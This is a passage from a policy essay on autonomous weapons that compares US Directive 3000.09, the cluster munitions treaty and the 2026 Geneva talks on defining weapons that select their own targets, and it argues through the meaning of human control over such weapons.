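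Barnaby's proposal addresses the fear of escalation better than Rogers's plan does, at least for missiles. It also shows that someone could welcome much of the technology and still reject deep strikes. But it doesn't settle how targets would be chosen. Defenders who can see the invading tanks can select them as targets themselves, whereas sensors and mines left to guard a border may have to distinguish tanks from the vehicles of fleeing civilians.

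### What the law required

Chapman believed that international law already prohibited what he called "killer robots". Beers describes him showing a publicity photograph of Grumman's Robotic Ranger, a small four-wheeled vehicle with two rocket tubes and a video camera. According to the caption, the vehicle had "autonomous target acquisition" and a means of telling friend from foe. Chapman took this to mean that the machine would decide who the enemy was and then fire. Grumman replied that a person at the other end of a three-kilometre optical fibre could override the machine's decision.

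Both descriptions may have been correct. If the vehicle fires unless the operator objects, it selects the target, and the operator can only prevent the attack. He has to notice a mistake in time, which was the situation that worried Borenstein. If the vehicle had to wait for his approval, he would have a much better chance of catching a mistake.

Chapman thought that such weapons were banned under the Geneva Conventions. He consulted experts including Telford Taylor, the chief American prosecutor at the later Nuremberg trials, and planned to take his case to the United Nations and the World Court. Beers does not say which rule Chapman had in mind. It may have been the one in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the conventions, that forbids attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. A submunition that attacked anything warm over a wide area might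 break this rule in a village, but it would be harder to show that it broke the rule over a tank column on an empty road. The rule therefore seems to restrict where armies may use such weapons more than it bans them outright.

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state has to consider the weapon's normal use but does not have to foresee every possible misuse. For a Skeet, a reviewer would have to ask whether normal use included attacks on roads that civilians were also using.

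In 1987 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a commentary on the protocol that discussed automated battlefields under Article 36. It said that long-distance and remotely controlled weapons, and weapons connected to sensors in the field, were leaving the soldier with less and less to do, and that countermeasures such as electronic jamming made combat more indiscriminate. It warned that technology would destroy people if they let it master them, but did not declare automated weapons illegal. It grouped remotely controlled weapons, whose targets a person may still choose, with weapons that respond to a sensor, so it did not draw the distinction that mattered to Chapman.

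Chapman would have had trouble enforcing any of this. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany had not ratified the protocol by the end of the 1980s. Only states can bring cases at the World Court, and the United States had withdrawn its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction after Nicaragua sued it. The General Assembly could have asked the court for an advisory opinion, but the opinion would not have bound the United States.

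Of these critics, Chapman came closest to demanding a ban, although he argued that one already existed. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman opposed letting computers make certain decisions. Jacky objected more broadly to developing artificial intelligence for weapons, but did not propose a treaty. Barnaby wanted to use the new technology for defence. Lemmons's booby traps would have been an obvious starting point for new rules, but he wrote that his editorial was "not the place to argue the merits of such weapons".

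## How US policy and the cluster munitions treaty drew the line

Two later texts deal more directly with weapons that find their own targets. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, bans most weapons that scatter explosive submunitions but exempts some in which each submunition looks for a target. By contrast, Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense first issued in 2012, requires senior officials to review most weapons that choose their own targets.

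### The two classes in the directive

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* lists later versions from May 2017 and January 2023.

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator can stop but that can attack without one. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, determine when to fire and steer itself.

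The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to "a human operator". The 2023 version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what their users intend. A Harpoon can lock on to a freighter that nobody selected, so on a literal reading it is autonomous. It is also semi-autonomous, because its crew intends it to hit only the ship they chose. To deal with this overlap, the directive classes "fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch homing munitions as semi-autonomous only if their users rely on tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the seeker's acquisition basket when it switches on are ones an operator selected.

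A Maverick meets this condition easily, because its seeker is already tracking the tank the pilot chose at launch. For a Harpoon or an AMRAAM, much depends on procedures, such as how recent the target report must be and how late the seeker switches on. The clause sets no minimum probability.

The operator may also select a group of targets. The 2023 version added a definition of a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A type of target, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. A commander can therefore select the tanks on a certain road, but not "enemy armour" in general. The definition doesn't limit the group's size, so a formation might contain ten tanks or several hundred.

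The directive does not apply to unguided munitions, mines, or munitions that an operator guides manually, for which it gives laser-guided and wire-guided weapons as examples. Because it excludes mines, it apparently does not cover a Skeet fired by an ERAM mine beside a road, though it does cover the same Skeet dropped from an aircraft. Scharre and Horowitz thought that mines that release a homing torpedo, as CAPTOR did, were arguably closer to loitering munitions than to ordinary mines, because the torpedo can pursue a target that no person chose.

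### Which weapons need senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

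At the first review, officials must verify that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets", and that the weapon will complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or ask for more input. By the second review, the developers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

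Semi-autonomous weapons do not need three senior officials to approve them twice, which is the main advantage of the class for a developer. They still need realistic tests, a legal review and trained operators, and the same general standard of human judgment applies to them. Someone must also document why the weapon is exempt from senior review.

Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from review. The largest group is defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles and rockets while an operator supervises. By Scharre and Horowitz's count, at least 30 countries had or were developing such systems, because these attacks come too quickly for a person to approve each shot. The exemption covers only attacks on objects, so a system that selected people as targets would need review.

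The table applies the directive to weapons from earlier sections. The entries are inferred from its definitions and are not official Pentagon classifications.

| Weapon and use | Class | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| TOW or laser-guided bomb | Outside the directive | No |
| Maverick locked on to a tank before launch | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Harpoon fired at a known ship | Semi-autonomous, if procedures keep other targets out of the basket | No |
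| Skeets dropped on a particular column | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Skeets dropped to attack any tanks in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Harpy searching for any radar of a given type | Autonomous | Yes |
| Supervised defence of a crewed ship against missiles | Autonomous | No, exempt |
| CAPTOR or ERAM | Outside the directive, as mines | No |

Outsiders cannot easily check how the Pentagon treats borderline cases. In October 2023, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reported that the Pentagon would not disclose which weapons had gone through senior review.

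Michael Horowitz, by then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon. The outlet reported that the 2023 revision had grown from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needed review and a working group to advise on it. It also reported that the revision imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision had not radically changed the policy, and called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

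The 2023 directive dropped a design rule that may matter more for today's drones. The 2012 version required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not select new targets if it lost contact with its operator. A drone designed to find a new target after losing its link would still need senior review, because it would have an autonomous mode.

### The revision ordered in 2026

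In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the order to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. As of early December there was no reliable public report of a new version, and the 2023 text is the latest known.

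The memorandum calls for faster adoption of artificial intelligence and for systems that respect the chain of command, but it gives no new definition of an autonomous weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a House committee's defence bill would have the Pentagon update the directive, while a Senate bill was more specific. Neither bill was certain to become law.

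### The dispute over the basket clause

The physicist Mark Gubrud belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics worried about military robots. In *Stopping Killer Robots*, a 2013 talk about a possible treaty, he cited the argument that weapons that select and attack targets by themselves cross a moral line. He took the new directive as a sign that the Pentagon intended to develop and use such weapons.

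He objects to the basket clause because it lets a weapon choose among several objects and still count as semi-autonomous. If a crew selects a flotilla of five warships and fires one missile at it, the seeker determines which ship the missile hits. If a freighter joins the group, the seeker may have no way to identify the five ships the crew selected.

On this view, only a set of instructions to its crew keeps the missile in the semi-autonomous class. A navy could change those instructions quickly without altering the missile. It could develop a seeker that is good at picking targets, skip the senior review because the planned procedures are strict, and then relax the procedures in a war. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* raised a similar concern, pointing out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but are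 classed as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone".

Under the directive, American commanders need specific approval to use a semi-autonomous weapon in a way that would require senior review. The crew must therefore follow the instructions, and a commander who relaxed them would break Pentagon policy.

That may be good enough for a department supervising its own forces, but it is much less useful for a treaty of the kind Gubrud wanted. A foreign inspector could learn what a missile's seeker can do by taking the missile apart, but not how recent a target report has to be before a crew may fire, or whether crews will follow that rule in a war.

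Scharre and Horowitz defended the distinction in 2015. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the original directive (Scharre 2023), and Horowitz later joined the Pentagon. They argued that a person who launches a homing weapon has chosen a particular ship or group of tanks to destroy, whereas a person who launches a Harpy has decided only to attack some radar of a certain type somewhere in a wide area.

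Their main example was the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War. It ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered toward the noise of a ship's propeller. A submarine captain found a ship and aimed at it before firing, and the microphones corrected his aim. Firing into an empty sea in the hope that the torpedo would find something would have wasted it.

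Scharre and Horowitz extended this argument to Skeets. They wrote that the submunitions search so briefly that a pilot who releases them without knowing of a specific group of vehicles will waste them. The weapon's physical limits therefore reinforce the rule about selecting a target, since a crew that ignored it would usually hit nothing.

This argument is persuasive where targets are scarce but less so where they are common. A SADARM submunition searches a circle 150 metres across, or about 0.018 square kilometres. If each square kilometre contains one randomly parked vehicle that the sensor would accept, a submunition released blindly has less than a 2% chance of finding one in its circle. With 100 such vehicles per square kilometre, the chance is 83%. A commander facing a crowded battlefield could therefore release submunitions without a particular group in mind and expect them to find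 targets. A low price also weakens the argument, because an army can afford to waste more of the weapons.

Scharre and Horowitz also thought that Gubrud's view was too broad. If a weapon selects targets merely because it has a seeker, then autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War and "this entire discussion is a lot of fuss for nothing". They wanted a definition that identified what was new. But a definition that covers old weapons can still be useful, since a treaty could permit existing torpedoes and restrict weapons that search for longer. Gubrud's objection also doesn't have to cover every seeker, because a Maverick locked on to one tank before launch isn't choosing among objects the way a missile that compares five ships is.

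They proposed clearer definitions, in which an autonomous weapon is one *intended* to attack targets that no person has specifically decided to attack. These definitions remove the overlap in the directive because both classes depend on intention. They don't address Gubrud's objection, since he was worried about what a weapon could do if its users' intentions changed. The Pentagon kept the word "can" in its 2023 version of the directive.

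They also suggested dropping the word "autonomous" and calling the two kinds "self-targeted" and "human-targeted" weapons. These terms would have prevented much of the confusion of the 1980s.

In 2021 Robert Work proposed a separate class, "two-stage fire-and-forget", in a paper on autonomous functions. A person first chooses what to attack and launches the weapon, and the weapon's sensor then finds something to hit. A Maverick needs only one stage because its seeker finds the tank before launch, whereas a Harpoon or a dispenser of Skeets needs two.

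Such a class would account for the fact that something important happens after launch without putting a Harpoon in the same category as a Harpy, but it would still be very broad. An AMRAAM fired at a lone aircraft and 40 Skeets dropped on a column are both two-stage attacks, although the pilot has chosen an individual target in the first case and only a group in the second. Officials would still have to decide which two-stage attacks need senior review.

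### Why the cluster munitions treaty favours sensors

Governments negotiated the Convention on Cluster Munitions because cluster bombs can hit civilians anywhere in the area they cover, and because some bomblets fail to explode at first and kill people years later. States that join the treaty may not use, make, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions. The United States and Russia have not joined.

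Article 2(2)(c) excludes some weapons from the definition of a cluster munition, in order to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". To qualify, a weapon must meet all five of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
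- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each also has an electronic feature that makes it deactivate itself, for example when its battery runs out.

The third condition limits harm across a wide area. A bomblet explodes wherever it lands, so it endangers a farmer in the next field even if nothing near him looks like a tank. A submunition that fires only at an object its sensor accepts should not fire at him. The other conditions mainly limit how many unexploded weapons remain. If 5% fail, a missile with 900 bomblets leaves about 45 unexploded, while ten shells with two submunitions each leave about one, which should stop working when its battery dies.

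A sensor alone did not guarantee that a submunition would explode. Human Rights Watch investigators in Yemen found American canisters that had landed with unexploded Skeet submunitions still attached, although the manufacturer had promoted the weapon as unusually reliable.

Under the treaty, it makes no difference whether a person selected the object. The negotiators compared submunitions that search for a target with bomblets that do not, and by that comparison onboard target selection protects civilians. The directive's drafters compared such weapons with a person who picks the target, so they treated selection by the weapon as something to control. Both judgments can be right, because a submunition that selects its own target may be safer than a bomblet and still more likely than a careful gunner to attack a tractor by mistake.

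But the third condition gives civilians, such as a tractor driver, only weak protection. It concerns what a submunition is designed to do and sets no limit on how often the sensor may be wrong. It also doesn't require the "target object" to be military. A submunition that reacted to 5% of tractors and stoves could therefore meet all five conditions, although the general laws of war would still forbid deliberate or indiscriminate attacks on civilians.

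### One submunition attack under both texts

Suppose a drone films 30 enemy tanks driving along a valley road, and a commander wants to send 40 smart submunitions against them. He could use one aircraft dispenser holding 40 Skeets, or 20 artillery shells, each holding two SADARM-type submunitions that meet the treaty's conditions on weight, self-destruction and deactivation.

He could also order an attack on the column in the film. After losing sight of the column, he might instead order an attack on any tanks in the valley.

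| Order and weapon | US directive | Treaty, for states that have joined |
|---|---|---|
| This column, one dispenser of 40 Skeets | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Banned |
| Any tanks in the valley, one dispenser of 40 Skeets | Autonomous, senior review | Banned |
| This column, 20 shells with two submunitions each | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Allowed |
| Any tanks in the valley, 20 shells with two submunitions each | Autonomous, senior review | Allowed |

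Changing the order changes the class only under the directive, where a column is a specific group and "any tanks" is just a type. Changing the weapon matters only under the treaty, which limits the number of submunitions in each shell or dispenser. The Skeet dispenser fails because it exceeds the limit whether one counts its 40 Skeets or the ten canisters that hold them. The shells qualify, although together they release just as many submunitions over the valley.

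Now suppose the column turns off the road and a convoy of refugees on tractors takes its place. If the commander ordered an attack on the column, the weapon is still semi-autonomous, because the class depends on what he intended. Under the directive, this is an "unintended engagement", and developers must make such events unlikely in both classes. The shells are also still legal under the treaty, because it regulates their design. Under the general laws of war, the attack's legality would depend partly on whether the commander had taken reasonable care to check that the column was still there.

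### One anti-ship shot under both texts

The cluster munitions treaty does not cover long-range anti-ship missiles, because each carries one large warhead and releases no submunitions. A state that has joined the treaty can buy any number of these missiles, even though a missile's seeker might have to select its target from among ten ships.

The missile in the earlier example, fired from 450 kilometres at a destroyer in a busy sea, is hard to classify under the directive. The crew has selected an individual target and may have followed every procedure, but there is only an 8% chance that no other ship is in the area the destroyer could have reached. The missile is semi-autonomous if "maximize the probability" means doing the best one can, even when that best is 8%, but not if the phrase implies that the procedures must actually work.

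The wording leaves another gap because the clause covers other "targets" in the basket, while elsewhere the directive uses "non-targets" for things the weapon should not hit. On a literal reading, a basket with one enemy destroyer and nine neutral freighters contains only one target, so the missile would pass. The drafters can hardly have wanted this, since a seeker may lock on to a freighter as readily as a destroyer. A future version could close the gap by referring to objects the seeker might attack.

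The clause also applies at the moment "when the seeker activates". The Exocets that sank the *Atlantic Conveyor* apparently locked on to chaff first and then searched again, so the ship they hit may not have mattered to the test.

Scharre and Horowitz, who defended the distinction, listed the anti-ship Tomahawk with Tacit Rainbow and the Harpy as a loitering munition, rather than a semi-autonomous weapon, because it could search a wide area. Yet its crews meant to fire it at particular ships that another sensor had reported. If even defenders of the clause classed it this way, good intentions and careful procedures are presumably not enough to make a weapon semi-autonomous when its search area is large.

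A minimum probability would make the clause easier to apply. Suppose the Pentagon required a 95% chance that no other ship was in the area the seeker had to search. With the same speeds as before and a fresh report of the destroyer's position, a crew could fire from about 65 kilometres in the busy sea and about 200 in the quiet one. If the report was half an hour old, the destroyer could be anywhere within 2,300 square kilometres at launch, and the crew could not meet the requirement from any distance in either sea. The crew would need a newer report, a good reason to expect the destroyer to hold its course, or a seeker that could reliably tell the destroyer from other ships.

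## Meaningful human control and weapons already in service

A minimum probability would settle only how sure a crew must be that no other ship is near its target. Campaigners and many governments want a broader rule about what people must know and do before a weapon uses force, which since 2013 they have usually called meaningful human control. Any such rule is hard to apply to weapons already in service, because a strict version could outlaw missiles that hardly anyone objects to and a loose one could permit nearly everything.

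### What Article 36 asked for

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British group that campaigns to reduce the harm weapons do and is named after the rule on legal reviews of new weapons. The group published *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* in April 2013, after the British government had told Parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 thought this promised too little, since a person who switches a machine on and walks away has controlled it in some sense. It asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

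The group later explained the word "meaningful" with two extreme cases. Hardly anyone would accept a machine that used force with no human involvement. But a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him, without knowing what he is attacking, has little control. Governments would have to work out how much control between these extremes was acceptable.

Article 36 suggested criteria for meaningful human control in a memo to diplomats in late 2013 and in *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016). The people who plan and launch an attack should understand the target, its surroundings and how the weapon recognises what it attacks. The technology has to be predictable enough for that understanding to be useful. Someone should be able to act in time if circumstances change, and particular people should be accountable for the result, as Lemmons had demanded in 1985.

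The group is concerned with area and time because commanders need to know about the place they are attacking. A commander who studies a valley at noon knows much less about it by three o'clock, and he may know nothing about the next valley. The law of war requires people to judge each attack. If an army could call a drone's whole patrol a single attack, one judgement at launch would have to cover everything the drone encountered.

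Horowitz and Scharre replied in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) that any standard should be checked against weapons already in use. Bomber crews in the Second World War often missed by kilometres, so a definition that only recent precision weapons could meet would be strange. They asked for an informed decision by a person, enough information to judge whether the attack was lawful, and a tested weapon with trained operators. They did not require anyone to be able to stop the weapon in flight.

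The United States objected to the word "control". In a 2018 working paper, it argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgement if he approved each strike by reflex. It preferred the phrase in its own directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Both objections count against treating the elements as a checklist. Nobody can call back an infrared Maverick after launch, but few people would ban it for that reason. The elements make more sense if one can partly compensate for another, so a crew that can't intervene would need better information and a shorter missile flight.

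### The argument from precedent

Horowitz and Scharre used existing weapons to keep the standard realistic. A stronger argument uses them to show that no new standard is needed at all:

1. Fire-and-forget weapons act alone after launch.
2. States accept these weapons as lawful.
3. Weapons that choose their own targets only extend what fire-and-forget weapons do.
4. States therefore need no new limit on weapons that choose their own targets.

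Governments rarely say this so directly, but the American statement *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020) started from a similar position. It proposed that experts clarify the law by considering how militaries had generally used autonomous functions and drawing conclusions from those uses. This is a sensible way to find out what the law already requires, but it favors existing practice and cannot show whether the law requires enough.

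Fire-and-forget weapons act alone after launch, except for those such as AMRAAM that may receive corrections in flight. An anti-personnel mine also acts alone once a soldier has laid it, yet most states have joined a 1997 treaty that bans such mines. States must therefore accept fire-and-forget weapons such as the Maverick for some reason other than that they act alone.

The most obvious reason the Maverick's independence was tolerable is that a person chose the target. If so, a weapon that chooses its own target removes that safeguard rather than merely extending the missile's independence. This argument is convincing for a missile that locks on before launch, because the pilot has seen the tank and the seeker only has to keep tracking it.

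The reply is weaker for weapons that find their targets only after launch. A Harpoon crew chooses a ship, but the missile may attack a different one. A commander who releases submunitions chooses a column of tanks but not which tanks in it they attack.

A defender of the precedent can therefore argue from the Harpoon and the Skeet instead of the Maverick. Seekers in both weapons pick among objects, and states have accepted these weapons too. This argument is better because the Skeet is more like the Harpy than the Maverick is. But armed forces accepted the Skeet for brief searches over ground where somebody has just seen tanks, and that precedent does not obviously cover a search of several hours.

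A series of small increases in range can hide how far practice has moved from a precedent. In the earlier example, a ship could be anywhere in 120 square kilometres by the end of a missile's 100-kilometre flight. Adding 10 kilometres to the flight increases that area to about 148 square kilometres, which hardly seems to justify a new rule. After 35 such additions, the area is about 2,500 square kilometres. Someone who accepted the first shot has no obvious point at which to object, but that does not mean the last shot is as well controlled as the first.

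The Harpy is the strongest precedent, since it has been on sale for decades and no treaty forbids it. But its history of lawful use does not settle the policy question of whether states should limit it, or successors that search for targets less distinctive than a radar.

### Four weapons measured by the elements

Two of Article 36's elements do little to distinguish the weapons in this dispute. In each case, someone launched the weapon and can be held accountable for doing so. In each case too, as far as is publicly known, the crew cannot recall the weapon after launch, whether it is an infrared Maverick, an early Harpoon, a Skeet or an original Harpy.

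What the crew knows about the target area differs far more, and much of the difference comes from time. Suppose that something the sensor could mistake for its target turns up in the area once every 30 minutes on average, an invented rate. The chance that nothing has turned up since a person last had a picture of the scene is:

*P* = e^(−*t*/30)

Here *t* is the time in minutes. The table applies this to the four weapons and, for comparison, to a long-range shot with the anti-ship Tomahawk. Each anti-ship shot relies on a fresh report of the ship's position.

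| Weapon and use | Time since a person's last picture | Area in which it might strike | Chance that nothing new has turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick fired from 3 km | 10 seconds | The object it is tracking | 99% |
| Skeets dropped on a column | 1 minute | At most about 0.3 km² | 97% |
| Harpoon fired from 100 km | 7 minutes | 120 km² | 79% |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk fired from 450 km | 31 minutes | 2,500 km² | 35% |
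| Harpy, full flight | 2.7 hours | 5,000 km², if the seeker reaches 5 km to each side | Under 1% |

Using a single rate makes the weapons at the bottom look better than they are, because more things will turn up in 5,000 square kilometres than in a third of a square kilometre. It also makes the Maverick look slightly worse than it is, since the missile is already tracking its tank and may not respond to something that arrives later.

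Under the American directive, the first three of these uses are semi-autonomous, the Harpy is autonomous, and the Tomahawk shot could be classed as either. The percentages do not fall into these two groups. By this measure, the Tomahawk shot is further from the Maverick than the Harpoon is, however officials classify it.

A weapon's place in the table can also change with how its crew uses it. If a crew set a Harpy to search for only five minutes, over a site where someone had just located enemy radars, there would be an 85% chance that nothing new had appeared. The Harpy would still be autonomous under the directive, but its crew would know more about what it was likely to hit than the crew firing the Tomahawk would.

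Predictability also depends on the target. A radar's signal is more distinctive than an engine's heat, so a Harpy may be less likely than a Skeet to mistake any one object for its target, even though it encounters many more objects. A Skeet is fairly predictable over an open road but not over a village.

These figures don't measure how good the decision to attack was. A pilot who locks a Maverick on to a friendly tank knows very well where the tank is but has still chosen the wrong target. A rule based on area and time would not have prevented that mistake, but it would cover long searches that a rule based on who picked the target might not.

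### Whether old weapons have already lowered the standard

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study international relations, agree that weapons in service set precedents but regard this as a problem. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they examined 28 air defence systems that automate parts of finding, tracking and attacking aircraft and missiles. They argue that decades of using such systems have shaped what armed forces consider an adequate role for a person, without governments ever openly deciding the matter.

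The human role in air defence systems often shrank to watching a screen and approving, or failing to stop, what the computer proposed. Bode and Watts write that an operator must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, grasp the situation outside, and be able to question the system instead of trusting it too much. They found that the speed and complexity of air defence made all three difficult.

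One case is the American Patriot system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the crew had very little time to question this. A person was formally in control but depended on the computer for nearly all of his information.

Their second study, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), covered 24 loitering munitions. Manufacturers usually say an operator approves each attack. Bode and Watts found it hard to establish how much control operators had over particular targeting decisions, and thought some of the weapons might already be technically able to attack without approval. They were also concerned about the weapons' use against people and in towns. They called for binding rules, including limits on how long such weapons may operate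 and over how large an area.

One reply is that accepting less human control over a ship's missile defences does not necessarily mean accepting it for attacks on a village, because incoming missiles arrive too fast for a person to weigh each shot. The American directive treats the two cases differently by exempting supervised defences from senior review. The Patriot case can also count against the claim that standards only fall. The Defense Science Board reviewed the system in 2005, found that crews had learned to trust the software, and recommended more operator involvement.

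Bode and Watts argue persuasively that a person can be present and still contribute little. Showing that the standard of human control has fallen is harder, because that requires evidence that it was once higher, and an anti-aircraft gunner in 1943 also fired at shapes he could barely identify. Their argument works best as a warning that if governments treat an existing weapon as proof of adequate control, nobody will check whether its crews have any.

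Türkiye made a related legal point in Geneva in August 2026, while resisting new obligations. It said that a rule of customary international law needs both consistent practice and a belief among states that the law requires that practice. The same distinction applies between what armies habitually do and what they are obliged to do, and Bode and Watts write mostly about the former.

### The definition the Geneva talks produced

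Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty whose 1980 protocol restricted mines and booby traps. A group of governmental experts has held most of these discussions since 2017. It decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

The group moved some way towards Article 36's elements. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group stated in its 2023 report that countries should limit the types of targets a weapon can engage, and the duration and scope of its operations. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a running draft dated 18 December, added limits on geographical scope and the number of engagements. It also included a request that states ensure that people could deactivate the weapons in time, or that the weapons could destroy or disable themselves.

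The word "meaningful" was dropped, and the December draft called instead for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Britain later preferred "control and human judgment", because under the law only people exercise judgement, never the system. Austria had defended a new term, arguing that new technology raised new problems. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* recounts that Austria pointed out that the cluster munitions treaty had also added to existing law.

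The hardest part to draft was which weapons the text should cover. In the version that delegates took up on 31 August 2026, paragraph 25 described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. The description excluded a system if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack had determined "the specific target" or group of targets. Setting the characteristics of potential targets was not enough to exclude it.

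That exclusion directly concerns the weapons of the 1980s. Brazil explained during the talks that the sentence was meant to avoid covering fire-and-forget weapons, which had existed for a long time, according to an automatic United Nations transcript that is not an official record (*Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Brazil accepted that aim but worried about a munition that someone sends after a specific target but that then searches for hours or even days while the situation changes.

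Brazil proposed to exclude a weapon only if people had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Switzerland, Panama and Nigeria supported the addition, and Germany was still studying it. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, Ireland called the existing sentence a loophole because an operator's assessment degrades the longer a system operates and the further it goes. The percentages in the table above support this reasoning.

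China, by contrast, wanted the definition to exclude long-existing technologies and conventional weapons that international law already regulated. It suggested deleting the sentence about target characteristics, which it feared might bring ordinary missiles into the definition. Türkiye insisted on keeping the exclusion in full.

This fear is reasonable because without an exclusion the main description, read literally, would cover the Harpoon, which dozens of navies own. That would not in itself ban the missile, because, as France and Pakistan pointed out, paragraph 25 only sets the scope, and the prohibitions and restrictions are in other paragraphs.

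### One adjective and a column of tanks

Delegates also argued over where to put the word "specific". The Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, suggested "specific group of targets". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted "group of specific targets", since the Chair's wording might let a commander name "tanks in general" as his group. Bangladesh agreed with the ICRC, arguing that people should determine the individual targets, not just their category. Russia accepted the Chair's wording but not the ICRC's.

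If a commander picks a particular column to attack with Skeets, he has determined a specific group, so the attack falls outside the definition under the Chair's wording. Under the ICRC's wording, however, someone could argue that he must also have determined each tank. He might meet that test if a drone had filmed all 30 tanks, but not if he knew only that a column was on the road.

Pakistan objected that, in practice, armed forces define groups by their characteristics. If "all vehicles that look like tanks" counted as a specific group, the exclusion would be broad enough to defeat the rule. It would exempt a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area, which Pakistan considered the "paradigm case" of what the talks were about.

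On 4 September the Chair answered that a specific group is one that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation, according to the United Nations transcript. If the system chooses which objects to attack within a class of targets, the exclusion does not apply. He added that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended it for.

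On this reading, the definition excludes an order to attack a particular column with Skeets but includes an order to attack any tanks in the valley. It also includes a Harpy searching for a type of radar. These results match the American directive.

The text also shares a weakness with the directive, since an inspector could examine a weapon's capabilities but not its users' decisions. For missiles that lock on after launch, the exclusion in the August draft was looser than the directive because it had no equivalent of the clause about the acquisition basket. A crew that picked one destroyer would have determined a specific target, even with nine freighters nearby and half an hour of flight ahead. The Chair's explanation covered groups but not how long a weapon may search.

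Delegations also disagreed about the verbs in the definition. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 2* reports that some wanted a system to count as autonomous only if it identified, selected and engaged targets by itself, while others warned that this would leave out many weapons. The Skeet, for example, fires when a signal resembles a warm engine, and a government that owned Skeets could claim that reacting to heat is not the same as identifying a tank.

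Russia, China, India and the United States also wanted the definition to mention lethality. Russia proposed the words "causing death to a person", because the group's mandate concerned lethal weapons and the draft also covered attacks that only damaged objects. A state reading that phrase strictly might claim that it excludes the Harpy, which attacks radars, even if the Harpy kills the radar's crew. The Chair kept a compromise under which a weapon still counts even if a particular use of it kills nobody.

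### What the Red Cross would add

Before the session, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a strong enough basis to start negotiating a binding treaty. It urged states not to narrow paragraph 25 and supported keeping the ban on using such weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects.

The ICRC asked for two further rules, one of which would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC had difficulty imagining realistic combat in which these weapons would not seriously risk breaking the law. A sensor may fail to recognise that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also feared that police forces and criminals would acquire the weapons.

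The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC's example of a target whose status can change was a civilian bus that carries troops for a while, then returns to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. Because objects like tanks remain military throughout, the rule would make it less likely that a lawful target becomes unlawful during a long search.

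Most of the weapons in this history would pass that second test on paper, because their designers built them to attack tanks, ships or radars. Passing it would not protect a farmer whose tractor sets off a Skeet. His safety depends largely on the limits on area and on how well the sensor works. The ERAM mine threw grenades when it detected people, which would break the first rule if the treaty covered mines.

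### A report, then a conference

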